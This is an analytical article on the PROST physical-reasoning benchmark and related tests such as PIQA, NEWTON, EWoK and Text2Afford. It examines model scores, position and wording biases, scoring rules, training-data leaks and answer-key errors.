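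Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues left out the sliding concept for T5 and for UnifiedQA, which is built on T5. T5 divides text differently from the other models and splits "ice" and "frost" into more than one token each, which breaks the rule that every option be a single token. The probability of a word split into several tokens is hard to compare fairly with that of a single token, and these two words appear in 1,560 of the 2,400 sliding questions (65%). The overall averages for T5 and UnifiedQA therefore cover nine concepts, so comparing them with the other models' averages would be misleading.

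Chance is also higher than 25% in one place, the seesaw questions, where the context names only two objects but there are four options. In the rows on Hugging Face, an apple and a brick are on the seesaw, and the options are apple, brick, coin and egg. A model that just picks one of the two objects in the context will be right half the time. Averaging that with the 25% a guesser would get on the puck questions gives 37.5% for mass. The general-purpose models averaged 36.5% on mass, so that result is no evidence that they know what things weigh.

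### Why the test has no training data and no pictures

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues included no training questions, to keep models from succeeding by accident. For the same reason, they wrote the templates by hand, so a model was unlikely to have already read the same sentences, though it could still recall relevant facts from other text.

The short lists of objects were also deliberate. PIQA, an earlier test of physical common sense, covers topics from taco shells to separating egg yolks, and it is hard to imagine giving a model experience of everything in it. With PROST's few objects, someone could let a model stack boxes and drop plates in a simulation and then see whether its PROST score rises. The researchers hoped this design would lead people to focus more on the quality of training data than on its size.

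PROST tests for physical experience with text alone, although the researchers believe that models need other kinds of data to succeed. They give two reasons for this choice. A model that learns from several kinds of input should still work when it has only one of them, just as a person can understand a text message about an object without seeing it. Text also allows direct comparison between models trained on text, on pictures or on moving through a simulated building, because any language model can read it.

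The PROST paper also warns that a high score would not guarantee that a model is capable of physical reasoning. A model could probably do well after training on similar sentences or on part of the test, so the paper asks researchers to use PROST only on models whose training data was not collected to help them do well on it.

It is now hard to ensure that a model has not seen PROST in training. Training exercises on Hugging Face include PROST questions with answers, and one of them, *task859 prost question generation*, uses PROST contexts to train models to write questions about a passage. A model trained on these exercises has seen parts of the test. The models in the 2021 paper all came out before PROST, so their scores are unaffected, but interpreting a high score from a recent model requires checking what it was trained on.

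### Whether people agree with the answers

Nine people checked the object lists. They agreed completely on the order of the objects by mass, height and circumference, and their agreement on which objects have each affordance was 94.6%. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't report which objects caused the disagreement. Bottles are a plausible candidate, since PROST counts them as breakable and many are plastic.

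The nine people judged the lists, not the questions. The paper calls PROST "trivially solvable for humans" but reports no test in which people answered the questions. Most adults would surely do well on the questions about breaking and rolling, but others are less clear. It takes a moment to see what it means for a staircase to lead to the top of a book, and a person could reasonably wonder whether a pile of flowers or a pile of salt is easier to carry across a room in one hand.

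In PROST's lists, flowers are easier to grasp than salt, because a hand can grasp flowers but not loose grains. The training exercises on Hugging Face give salt as the answer to the same question. This may be an error, since the exercises also give steel as the surface on which a ball bounces least, even though snow is one of the options. But if some people would also choose salt, a model's score on the grasping questions should be compared with a human score below 100%, which can only be measured by giving people the test.

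## What models scored on PROST, and what the scores show

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested 21 models on PROST in 2021. The thirteen that answered questions on all ten concepts had overall scores from 23.6% for the smallest GPT-2 to 31.8% for ALBERT-XL, a masked model from Google. Random guessing gets about 25%. Each of the 21 models did worse than chance on at least one concept. The researchers concluded that models trained on text fall far short of human physical reasoning, and that larger ones would do little better.

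All 21 models are long out of date. The largest had about 2.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. But no later paper has published PROST results in such detail, which makes it possible to work out how the models may have arrived at their answers.

### Where the points came from

The overall score is an average across six affordances and four other concepts (direction, mass, height and circumference). The table below also gives an average for the affordances alone, calculated from the published score for each concept. Within each family, models are listed from smallest to largest.

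| Family | Parameters (millions) | All concepts (%) | Affordances only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 117 | 26.1 | 21.2 |
| GPT-2 | 124, 355, 774, 1,558 | 23.6, 26.8, 26.4, 30.1 | 20.1, 23.8, 22.0, 28.0 |
| BERT | 110, 336 | 25.5, 26.7 | 21.6, 20.2 |
| RoBERTa | 125, 355 | 28.9, 31.3 | 26.1, 24.4 |
| ALBERT | 12, 18, 59, 223 | 26.7, 29.6, 31.8, 29.8 | 25.7, 26.2, 25.5, 24.0 |
| T5 (no sliding) | 61, 223, 738, 2,852 | 27.0, 30.1, 30.8, 33.3 | 26.3, 27.4, 27.3, 29.6 |
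| UnifiedQA (no sliding) | as T5 | 26.6, 27.1, 39.2, 46.7 | 28.1, 34.1, 31.1, 39.5 |

ALBERT-XL, with 59 million parameters, has the best overall score of the 13 models tested on all of PROST, but it ranks fifth on the six affordances, averaging 25.5%. GPT-2 XL ranks first on affordances, at 28.0%. The 13 models average 23.7% on affordances, slightly below chance. ALBERT-XL scored 6.8 points above chance overall, and the affordances contributed only 0.3 of those points. The other 6.5 came from direction, mass, height and circumference.

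More than half of those 6.5 points require no physical knowledge. ALBERT-XL scored 38.7% on mass, where a model can score 37.5% by guessing between the two objects on the seesaw.

Its 46.7% on direction has a similar explanation. Each of the four ball questions is worth a fifth of the direction score, and the 12 walker questions together make up the remaining fifth, so 46.7% means two right answers about the ball and four about the walker. Always answering "ground" gets two of the ball questions right, because a dropped ball and a ball just past its highest point are both moving toward the ground. The walker always turns, so guessing among the three directions not named in the passage gets about four of the 12 right. Seven of the 17 general-purpose models scored exactly 46.7%. They may have reached it another way, but the score is no reason to think they understood gravity, even though direction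 had the highest average of any concept (46.3%).

ALBERT-XL scored 42.0% on height and 37.4% on circumference, the remaining two. Both scores are well above chance, but a model can reach 50% on these questions while ignoring the superlative. For example, a model that always picks the largest object gets every "longest" question right and every "shortest" one wrong.

### The order of the objects

The PROST paper also reports each model family's average accuracy when the correct object came first, second, third or last in the passage.

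| Family | Right answer first (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 41.0 | 27.7 | 18.8 | 51.9 |
| ALBERT | 32.5 | 25.8 | 9.7 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 | 29.9 | 23.1 | 8.1 | 42.0 |
| T5 | 52.4 | 21.1 | 1.9 | 35.2 |
| RoBERTa | 39.0 | 28.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Average of all seven families | 35.7 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 40.0 |

On average, the models were right 40% of the time when the correct object came last in the list and 9% of the time when it came third. A person who knows that glasses break would pick the glass as the object likely to break, whatever its position.

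A program that ignored the objects and picked the first one 36% of the time, the second 25%, the third 9% and the last 30% would produce much the same pattern. Its accuracy when the correct answer is in a given position would equal how often it picks that position, so its four accuracies would add up to 100. The models' averages in the table add up to 109.7, which puts them only about 2.4 points above chance when averaged over the four positions.

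Position bias can outweigh a real link between "glass" and "break", so it doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. Researchers could check for this by measuring how probable each word is at each position in a sentence unrelated to breaking, then correcting the scores. The published scores include no such correction, so they reflect both what a model associates with breaking and which word came last.

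### What the superlative gaps add

The paper also reports the gap between each model's scores on ordinary questions ("most likely to break") and on their inverses ("least likely to break"). The gap averages 17.6 points across the general-purpose models and the nine concepts that have inverses. Breaking has the largest average gap, at 27.7 points.

PROST contains equal numbers of both versions, so the overall score is the midpoint between the two accuracies, and anyone can recover them from the score and the gap:

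higher accuracy = score + gap / 2
lower accuracy = score − gap / 2

The table shows what imaginary answerers using known methods would score on the questions about breaking, for comparison with the actual results.

| Imaginary answerer | Ordinary (%) | Inverse (%) | Score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the last object | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Always picks something breakable, ignoring "most" and "least" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
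| Picks something breakable half the time, and the last object otherwise | 62.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Has a fixed order of favourite words, in which breakable and unbreakable things alternate | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Knows what breaks and reads the whole question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Some of the real results come close to these.

| Model and concept | Score (%) | Gap (points) | Better version (%) | Worse version (%) |
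|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, stacking | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25 | 25 |
| T5-large, breaking | 25.2 | 37.7 | 44 | 6 |
| GPT-2 XL, rolling | 36.3 | 51.5 | 62 | 11 |
| RoBERTa-base, breaking | 45.0 | 89.6 | 90 | 0 |
| UnifiedQA-3B, breaking | 81.4 | 13.4 | 88 | 75 |

T5-small and T5-base both scored 25.0% on stacking with a gap of 0.0, the same result as always picking the last object or always picking the first. Random guessing would usually leave a gap of a point or two, so two gaps of zero suggest that these models were choosing by position. T5-small also has the smallest average gap of any model (5.5 points), so a small gap is a sign of understanding only if the score is also high.

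T5-large was right 44% of the time on one version of the breaking question and 6% on the other, so something about the objects, apart from their position, was affecting its choices. Averaging the two versions hides this. T5-large's average on breaking is almost the same as T5-small's on stacking, and both look like the result of guessing.

RoBERTa-base is the extreme case. It scored 45.0% on the breaking questions because it was right about 90% of the time on one version and almost never on the other. This means it picked from the same group of objects nearly every time, whatever the superlative. The published gaps are unsigned, so they don't show which group this was. If RoBERTa-base favoured the breakable objects, it resembles the answerer that knows what breaks but ignores "most" and "least". It would then have separated the five breakable objects from the five unbreakable ones almost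 perfectly, but failed to use the rest of the sentence correctly.

RoBERTa-base may instead assign some of these words a higher probability than others in almost any sentence. If a model ranked the ten words in a random but fixed order, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that all five words in one group ranked above all five in the other. The 17 general-purpose models produced 98 scores on affordances, so one such coincidence would not be surprising. RoBERTa-large, which is nearly three times the size and had the same amount of training text, scored only 23.8% on breaking, with a gap of 31.5 points. This makes luck more plausible, since a larger model would normally also learn a simple fact that a smaller one had learned. Having RoBERTa-base fill the blank in "The ___ is the most likely to be blue" would help test this explanation. If it still chose from the same five objects, its score on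 breaking would mostly reflect a general preference for those words.

Word preferences could also explain why a model scores below chance. The general-purpose models averaged only 19.9% on both sliding and bouncing. An answerer that always prefers words in the same order scores 20% if the two kinds of surface alternate in that order. It picks the odd one out too rarely, because any of the other three objects can rank above it. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the models had the facts backwards, for example by treating snow as a good surface for bouncing balls. The average gaps on sliding and bouncing, 19.2 and 16.6 points, are also close to the 20-point gap this answerer would have. The match is loose, because these are averages over models that probably mixed several habits.

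### A model trained to answer questions

UnifiedQA-3B did much better than the general-purpose models. It scored 46.7% overall, compared with 33.3% for T5-3B, the model it is built on. On breaking, it scored 81.4% and T5-3B scored 33.8%. UnifiedQA-3B was right about 88% of the time on one version of the breaking question and 75% on the other, so it must have used the superlative.

Picking the odd one out could also produce a high score, but that strategy should work at least as well on grasping, where UnifiedQA-3B scored only 24.8%. Knowledge of what breaks therefore better explains its score of 81.4%.

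That knowledge was narrow, since UnifiedQA-3B averaged 29.0% across stacking, rolling, grasping and bouncing, about the same as T5-3B's 28.6%. Its other large gains were in height (55.2%) and circumference (66.9%), both above the 50% that a model can reach while ignoring the superlative. Reporting bias may explain why the model did well on breaking but not on stacking, though the data are not enough to confirm this. The school exams and reading tests used to fine-tune UnifiedQA may also have covered fragile materials more than stacking.

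Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues considered UnifiedQA the best-qualified of their models and took its 46.7% as a sign that text alone is unlikely to produce human-like reasoning. Its score on breaking is evidence against this, since a model trained only on text learned both which of ten objects break and what "least likely" means. T5-3B scored only 33.8% on the same concept, so either the extra training taught UnifiedQA about breaking, or T5-3B had already learned something about it that fill-in-the-blank questions didn't elicit. The results don't show which, because UnifiedQA also got the questions in a different format.

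The format didn't always help. UnifiedQA's two smallest versions scored 0.0% on direction, getting all 16 questions wrong. Random guessing would do this only about once in 100 attempts, so the models were probably making a consistent error. They may have repeated the direction named in the passage, which would get every walker question wrong because the walker always turns.

The researchers then fine-tuned UnifiedQA-3B further on PIQA, the earlier test of everyday physical common sense, for 100,000 steps, and measured its scores on both tests every 2,000 steps. This lowered its PROST score. They suggest that the model learned more about PIQA's style and vocabulary than about the physical ideas the two tests share. The model may also have become worse at answering four-option questions like PROST's, because PIQA's have only two options. The experiment used one model, and it shows that training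 on one physical test can fail to carry over to another. It doesn't show which test better measures physical knowledge.

### Whether larger models did better

The 2021 paper found that larger models did little better. T5-3B has about 47 times as many parameters as T5-small but scored only 6.3 points higher, and ALBERT-XL beat ALBERT-XXL, which is almost four times its size. The paper predicts that even much more text is "unlikely to lead to more than marginal improvements", because people don't learn physical reasoning by reading.

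The paper's scores only partly support the observation. In every family with more than one size, the largest model scored higher overall than the smallest. On the affordances alone, the same was true of GPT-2, T5 and UnifiedQA, but the largest versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT scored lower than their smallest versions. UnifiedQA's score on breaking rose with each increase in size, from 27.1% to 36.5%, 43.6% and 81.4%.

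Scores for larger models followed within a year. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a report on the model of that name by the open research group EleutherAI, gives PROST scores for 12 models, obtained with shared software that runs many tests in a standard way. The results published with *bloom*, BigScience's multilingual model from July 2022, add one more model. PIQA, where guessing scores 50%, is included for comparison.

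| Model | PROST (%) | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FairSeq, 125 million parameters | 21.5 | 66.8 |
| FairSeq, 355 million | 25.7 | 69.0 |
| FairSeq, 1.3 billion | 25.7 | 73.1 |
| FairSeq, 2.7 billion | 23.0 | 75.1 |
| FairSeq, 6.7 billion | 27.2 | 76.2 |
| FairSeq, 13 billion | 25.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.7 | 75.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, 20 billion | 29.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 25.4 | 69.0 |
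| GPT-3 Babbage | 27.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 28.8 | 76.7 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci (largest) | 26.7 | 79.1 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 29.8 | 78.1 |

FairSeq and GPT-3 improved on PIQA with every increase in size, while their PROST scores rose and fell between 21.5% and 28.8%. DaVinci scored lower on PROST than the smaller Curie.

The scores in this table aren't directly comparable with the 2021 ones because they were averaged differently. BLOOM's published score corresponds to exactly 5,578 right answers out of 18,736, so every question counted equally, whereas the 2021 paper gave equal weight to each concept. If every question counts equally, ALBERT-XL's 2021 score becomes 28.7% and GPT-2 XL's becomes 28.1%. BLOOM has 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and scored 1.7 percentage points higher, so the prediction held up well through 2022.

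Most of the differences between the 2022 models are too small to mean much. The EleutherAI report gives a standard error of 0.3 points, calculated as if all 18,736 questions were independent. Counting only the 796 distinct questions raises it to about 1.5 points. EleutherAI counted PROST among the tests on which GPT-NeoX-20B beat the largest FairSeq model. That 4.4-point lead is borderline, because with the larger error it is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

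Scores that stay near chance as models get larger are also weak evidence that text lacks the necessary information. The same EleutherAI report includes university exam questions in abstract algebra, also with four options. The four GPT-3 models scored 17%, 22%, 22% and 22% on these, and the FairSeq models scored between 18% and 26% with no upward trend. Textbooks cover abstract algebra thoroughly, so these scores can't mean that text leaves it out. Models of that generation had not learned to use the information in their training text, or couldn't use it in that form of question, and the same could be true of stacking and bouncing. Results from much larger models also overturned the same researchers' similar conclusion about colour.

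The most recent scores come from Adak and colleagues, who tested three models in 2024 to see whether training on their own dataset, Text2Afford, would help with physical reasoning. Each item in the dataset pairs a sentence with an object it mentions and records whether a person could perform a given action on that object.

| Model | PROST before (%) | PROST after (%) | PIQA before (%) | PIQA after (%) |
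|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 42 | 74 | 78 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 13 | 16 | 57 | 59 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 34 | 38 | 72 | 75 |

Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that was further trained to follow instructions, scored 36% before fine-tuning. This is higher than any score in the 2022 table, although the model is far smaller than BLOOM. Its training in following instructions may account for this, and so may better or more plentiful text. UnifiedQA-3B, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored higher in 2021, with about 43% on the nine concepts it attempted, counting every question equally.

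FLAN-T5-xl's result shows even more clearly that training and format affect scores. The model scored 13%, 30 points below UnifiedQA-3B, though the two are about the same size and both descend from T5. That gap is far larger than any effect of size in the 2022 results. Always choosing the first option would score 25%, so many of FLAN-T5-xl's answers may have matched none of the options. The two studies probably worded their questions differently, and neither score is a clean measure of what the model knows about objects.

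The gain from fine-tuning is hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B improved on five of PROST's six affordances, but only one of the six, grasping, is among the 15 actions that Text2Afford covers. The training therefore can't have raised the scores on stacking or bouncing by directly teaching the model which objects stack or bounce. It may have made the model better at using the physical properties of objects, which is how Adak and colleagues interpret the gain. Or it may have taught the model to give short, definite answers to questions about objects. Training another copy on the same number of yes/no questions about an unrelated subject, such as geography, would help distinguish these explanations.

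The research literature appears to contain no PROST score for any leading model of 2025 or 2026, although a developer may have published one elsewhere. Older models' scores are a poor guide to how these models would do. A leading model would very likely know, for example, that a glass is the most likely to break among several objects dropped from a balcony. A high score would still be hard to interpret, because the model may have seen PROST in training. Anyone who runs the test now should report accuracy separately for each concept, for each position of the correct answer, and for ordinary and inverse questions.

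## Other text-only tests and the effect of their format

PROST covers 42 kinds of object and uses the same question format for nearly all of them. Other text-only tests of this knowledge, including PIQA, NEWTON, EWoK and Text2Afford, cover far more objects and use other formats. Depending on the test, a model chooses between two procedures, rates an object, matches sentences to situations or answers yes or no. The format affects scores so much that some of the worst results are weak evidence about what the models knew.

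### A question from each test

In PIQA, the test on which GPT-3 and BLOOM scored far above their PROST results, each item consists of a goal and two proposed ways to reach it. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, the choices are to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a trash bag. To build PIQA, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers craft and repair projects from the website Instructables to get them thinking about unusual uses of household things. The workers then wrote a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that doesn't. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

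The set has over 16,000 training items, about 2,000 development items and about 3,000 test items. To remove accidental clues in the wording, the researchers trained simple classifiers on BERT's numerical representations of the items and dropped those whose answers the classifiers could predict.

*NEWTON* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tests knowledge of single properties of objects. It covers 700 household objects and eight attributes, such as brittleness, sharpness and elasticity. In a typical question, a model must rate how easily an object breaks under a sudden impact as low, moderate or high. At least four crowd workers rated each object-attribute pair on the same scale, and the researchers kept the 2,800 pairs for which at least three-quarters of the workers agreed on a rating of low or high. From these they generated 160,000 questions, which include ratings, comparisons of objects,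 and scenarios, such as which of four objects to put at the bottom of a backpack.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) has 4,374 items, designed so that no sentence is right or wrong by itself. Each item has two contexts and two sentences to match with them. For example, one template could produce the contexts "Ali's item is a blanket" and "Ali's item is milk", with the sentences "Ali can fold it" and "Ali can pour it". A model gets half a point if it treats folding as more plausible after the blanket than after the milk, and half a point if it does the reverse for pouring, so knowing that one sentence is more common than the other doesn't help.

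For Text2Afford, Adak and colleagues collected 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object mentioned in it. Three trained annotators judged whether a person could do each of 15 things to each object, for a total of 35,520 labels: grasp, lift, throw, push, fix, ride, play, watch, sit on, feed, row, pour from, look through, write with and type on. According to the labels, a person can only sit on the deck in "The snake was hissing underneath the deck".

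The table gives the scores of people and early models on the other three tests. Text2Afford needs a separate discussion because its scores depend on the format.

| Test | Guessing | People | Early models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, after fine-tuning | 50% | 94.9% | BERT 66.8%, GPT 69.2%, RoBERTa 77.1% |
| NEWTON, ratings | varies | 84.4% | GPT-4 49.7% |
| NEWTON, scenarios | 25% | none given | GPT-3.5 Turbo 54.7%, GPT-4 87.7% |
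| EWoK | 50% | 95% | Falcon-40B-Instruct 80%, the best of 20 models |

BERT came last on PIQA partly because the researchers had removed items whose answers could be predicted from BERT's own output. When the two solutions differed by a single word, RoBERTa was right 90% of the time if the word was "spoon", 75% if it was "water" and 66% if it was "freeze". Bisk and colleagues suggest that "water" was harder than "spoon" because water has many more properties and uses to learn.

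Ivanova and colleagues filled each EWoK template in five ways, changing the names, objects and places but not the idea being tested. The scores of two of the 20 models varied by 7 percentage points between versions, so a gap of a few points between two models on such a test may be due to the choice of objects.

### Scores from 2026, and the same questions in many languages

All the models in the table are out of date. Newer scores come from *Global PIQA* (2025), a successor to PIQA that more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote by hand. Its 2026 revision includes GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though stronger models have since replaced them. One part of the test has 100 two-option items in each of 136 language varieties. Speakers wrote these items directly in their own language, and about 60% depend on local foods, customs or traditions. The other part has 103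 four-option questions, partly inspired by PROST and EWoK and translated from English into 131 varieties.

Some closed commercial systems averaged above 90% on both parts. The best model with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 82.4% on the translated questions and 84.9% on the local ones.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between languages. On the translated questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. In Ekpeye, which is spoken in Nigeria, the best model scored 33%, where guessing gives 25%. The translated questions are the same in every language, so a system that answers nearly all of them in English has the physical knowledge and fails in Ekpeye because it can't read the questions well. In Lingala, the best score was 92% on the translated questions but 72% on the local ones, which suggests that the model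 could read Lingala but knew less about everyday life where people speak it. The gap may have other causes, however, because the local questions vary in difficulty from one language to another.

### Text2Afford in three formats

Adak and colleagues tested models on the same 15 actions in three formats. Masked models such as RoBERTa-large filled the blank in "[object] can be used for ___ by human", and the researchers ranked the 15 actions by probability. Versions of these models trained on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) scored how strongly the original sentence supported each completed statement. Models that generate text, such as FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT, answered a yes/no question about each action.

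| Format | Model | Guessing | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the blank | RoBERTa-large | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Inference | RoBERTa-large, trained on inference | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Yes/no | FLAN-T5-large | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Yes/no | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Yes/no | Falcon-40B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

"With examples" means fine-tuning on 124 examples for RoBERTa-large and including five worked examples in the prompt for the other models. The 0.18 comes from the paper, and the 0.50 follows from the paper's accuracy rule, which also explains why the yes/no scores are so low.

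For each object, the researchers compare every possible action with every impossible one. A comparison counts as right if the possible action has the higher score. For the deck, this means 14 comparisons, each between sitting on it and one of the other actions. A masked model gives each action its own probability, so one of the two nearly always wins and guessing scores 0.5. With yes/no answers, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and a tie counts as wrong. The model therefore wins a comparison only by saying yes to the possible action and no to the impossible one. For a single object,

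score = (share of possible actions that get a yes) × (share of impossible actions that get a no)

Answering yes to a random half of the actions scores about 0.25. Always answering no scores 0, although it matches about 86% of the labels, because the average action is possible for only 333 of the 2,368 objects.

The main text of the paper describes a stricter rule, under which a possible action must outscore all the impossible ones. The published guessing baseline fits only the rule above, which appears in the appendix. To compute the baseline, the researchers gave each object between 0 and 9 yeses at random. With k yeses, the probability that a given possible action gets a yes and a given impossible one gets a no is k/15 × (15 − k)/14. This averages 0.186 over the ten values of k, close to the published 0.18. The stricter rule would give a much lower figure.

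RoBERTa-large's 0.55 is therefore barely better than chance, while ChatGPT's 0.41 is more than twice its baseline. A model that is right about 64% of the possible actions and 64% of the impossible ones scores 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. If ties earned half a point, the same answers would score 0.64, well above RoBERTa-large's score before fine-tuning. Adak and colleagues conclude that even leading models need fine-tuning for this task, because the models that generate text scored below a fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0.58, but the treatment of ties undermines that comparison.

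FLAN-T5-large's score of 0.06 is poor under any scoring rule, but a model that said yes to 94% of the questions regardless of the object would also score about 0.06 (0.94 × 0.06). The score may reflect a tendency to say yes, or to say no, more than ignorance of what people can lift or throw.

RoBERTa-large's rise from 0.55 to 0.77 also has more than one possible explanation. Its 124 training examples came from 62 common objects, each with one possible and one impossible action. These are too few to teach a model the uses of the objects in the test, so RoBERTa-large may already have encoded many of those uses and learned from the examples how to answer. It may also have learned which actions are usually possible. People can lift 851 of the objects but write with only 3, so a model that always ranked lifting above writing would do well without using any information about the object. Adak and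 colleagues report no score for such a fixed ranking.

The labels are uncertain too. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

As a check, three postgraduates relabelled 200 of the cases on which the annotators had agreed most. They matched the majority answer 86%, 87% and 91% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of human skill, since always answering no would match about 86% of all the labels. On 200 cases with low agreement, the postgraduates mostly felt that the sentence gave too little information. One such case was whether a person can sit on tree branches that the sentence mentions as a raw material.

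### Why the most probable answer may not be the best one

When researchers score a model by probability, they usually take the most probable option as its answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed how this can go wrong. In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model also gives probability to good answers that aren't on the list, such as "bathtub", which leaves less for "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this effect, in which different wordings of the same idea take probability from each other, surface form competition.

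Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.5 and "a bathtub" 0.2, but neither is a listed option. Of the options, "puddle" gets 0.004 and the correct one, "whirlpool bath", gets 0.002. A program that compares only the options records "puddle" as the model's answer, even though the model put 70% of its probability on the right idea.

The researchers correct for this by dividing each probability by the probability of the same words after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". If this second probability is 0.0008 for "puddle" and 0.00001 for "whirlpool bath", then "puddle" is 5 times as likely after the question as after the neutral phrase, and "whirlpool bath" is 200 times as likely, so the corrected answer is "whirlpool bath".

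Their measurements on GPT-3 show a similar effect. After "The bar closed because", the model assigned a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and about −20 to "it was 3:30 AM". If these are natural logarithms, the second ending was about 55 times less likely, though it explains the closing equally well. When the researchers reversed the order, so that the model predicted "the bar closed" after each time, both scores were about −12.

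The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% with plain probabilities and 58.0% with the correction. On the easy questions in ARC, another science test, the correction lowered its score from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the drop to those questions' bias towards stock phrases, which are probable anyway.

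According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition can't change the result if the total probability of everything outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the bathtub example, 0.99 of the probability is outside the list and the gap is 0.002, so competition can decide the answer. If a prompt that lists the options leads the model to put 0.6 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.3 on "puddle", only 0.1 remains for other words, which is less than the gap of 0.3, so competition can't change the answer. As the title implies, however, moving probability onto the options doesn't guarantee a better score.

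### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A researcher can also ask the model which answer is right. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with reading the model's probabilities, using tests of grammar, word prediction and plausibility. One item begins "The archer released the" and continues with either "arrow" or "interview". They checked which word the model gave a higher probability at that point, and they also prompted it with the unfinished sentence and asked which of the two words was more likely to come next.

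Asking a model questions and reading its probabilities often gave different results, and reading the probabilities nearly always did at least as well. The more a prompt differed from plain word prediction, the less the answers matched the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They tested only six models and gave them no worked examples. Two of the GPT-3.5 models did relatively well when asked about pairs like the arrow and the interview.

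Ivanova and colleagues found the same pattern in EWoK, even with two worked examples in the prompt. When they asked for a plausibility rating from 1 to 5, many models gave everything the same rating. EWoK's usual scoring gives half credit for such ties. Without that credit, Llama-3-70B scored 59% and MPT-7B scored 2%, although MPT-7B had scored respectably when tested on its probabilities.

NEWTON's ratings probably contain a similar case, though Wang and colleagues don't mention it. A model that matches the majority rating earns credit in proportion to the share of workers who gave it, so the maximum score is the human score rather than 100%. For brittleness, the maximum is 82.6. Five models scored exactly 6.1, which is what they would get by giving every object the same rating, presumably "high". The researchers kept only pairs with ratings at the two ends of the scale, so a model that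 rated every object "low" would get all the remaining credit, 82.6 − 6.1 = 76.5, which is exactly what GPT-4 scored.

GPT-4's highest score on any of the eight attributes may therefore come from rating every object as hard to break. It could still tell brittle objects from tough ones to some extent, because when Wang and colleagues gave it four objects and asked which was the most or least brittle, it was right 67.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

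Researchers can't always choose between the two methods, because developers of closed systems often restrict access to word probabilities. OpenAI removed access to most of them for one of its models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. *Global PIQA* recommends asking for most uses, because choosing by probability can be hard for a model without worked examples. Today's leading models have had much more training in answering questions than the models of 2023, so their answers probably reflect more of what they know.

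### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

To reduce the risk that models train on EWoK's questions, Ivanova and colleagues require anyone who downloads them to agree to report any such training. They also keep the templates in password-protected archives that web crawlers can't read.

Llama-3-8B's PROST score rose from 36% to 42% after fine-tuning on Text2Afford, but part of the gain may come from a leak. To prepare the model for the target test, Adak and colleagues added a sample of that test's questions to the training data, 500 in the case of PIQA. PIQA has a separate training set, but PROST doesn't, so they sampled from the PROST test itself and removed those questions before measuring the score.

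But the paper mentions removing only the sampled questions, not PROST's copies of them with the objects in other orders. If the 500 sampled questions were chosen at random, about 46% of the remaining questions had a reordered copy in the training data. The model can't have learned all of these, because its score would then have risen to about 65%. Still, the sampled questions would have covered stacking and bouncing, which Text2Afford leaves out, so they are a simpler explanation for gains on those concepts than a better general grasp of physical properties.

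Mistakes in the answer key can also distort scores. In one NEWTON scenario, a robot sorts objects by tossing them into bins, and the model must choose which of four objects to remove. The sensible choice is a fragile one, but the published template marks as correct an object with low brittleness and high elasticity, which is the best one to toss. GPT-4 scored 50.8%, its lowest on the nine scenarios, and Wang and colleagues treat the low score as a weakness of the model.

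A similar scenario, in which the model must choose what to remove from a table where children will play, suggests that the answer key is wrong. GPT-4 picked the sharp object 91.8% of the time and FLAN-T5-xl only 17.4%, perhaps because FLAN-T5-xl ignored "remove" and chose something suitable for children. The same mistake would explain why FLAN-T5-xl scored 72.9% on the robot question, far above GPT-4. A reversed key doesn't explain everything, since a model that always chose a fragile object would have scored close to zero.

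Two of the ten sample items that Adak and colleagues print from Text2Afford also have odd labels. In one, fences are labeled as something a person can throw but not lift. In the other, a calendar page is labeled as something a person can grasp, lift and throw, although the sentence is about users sharing their events on the page, so it is almost certainly a web page. The dataset was meant to capture distinctions of this kind.

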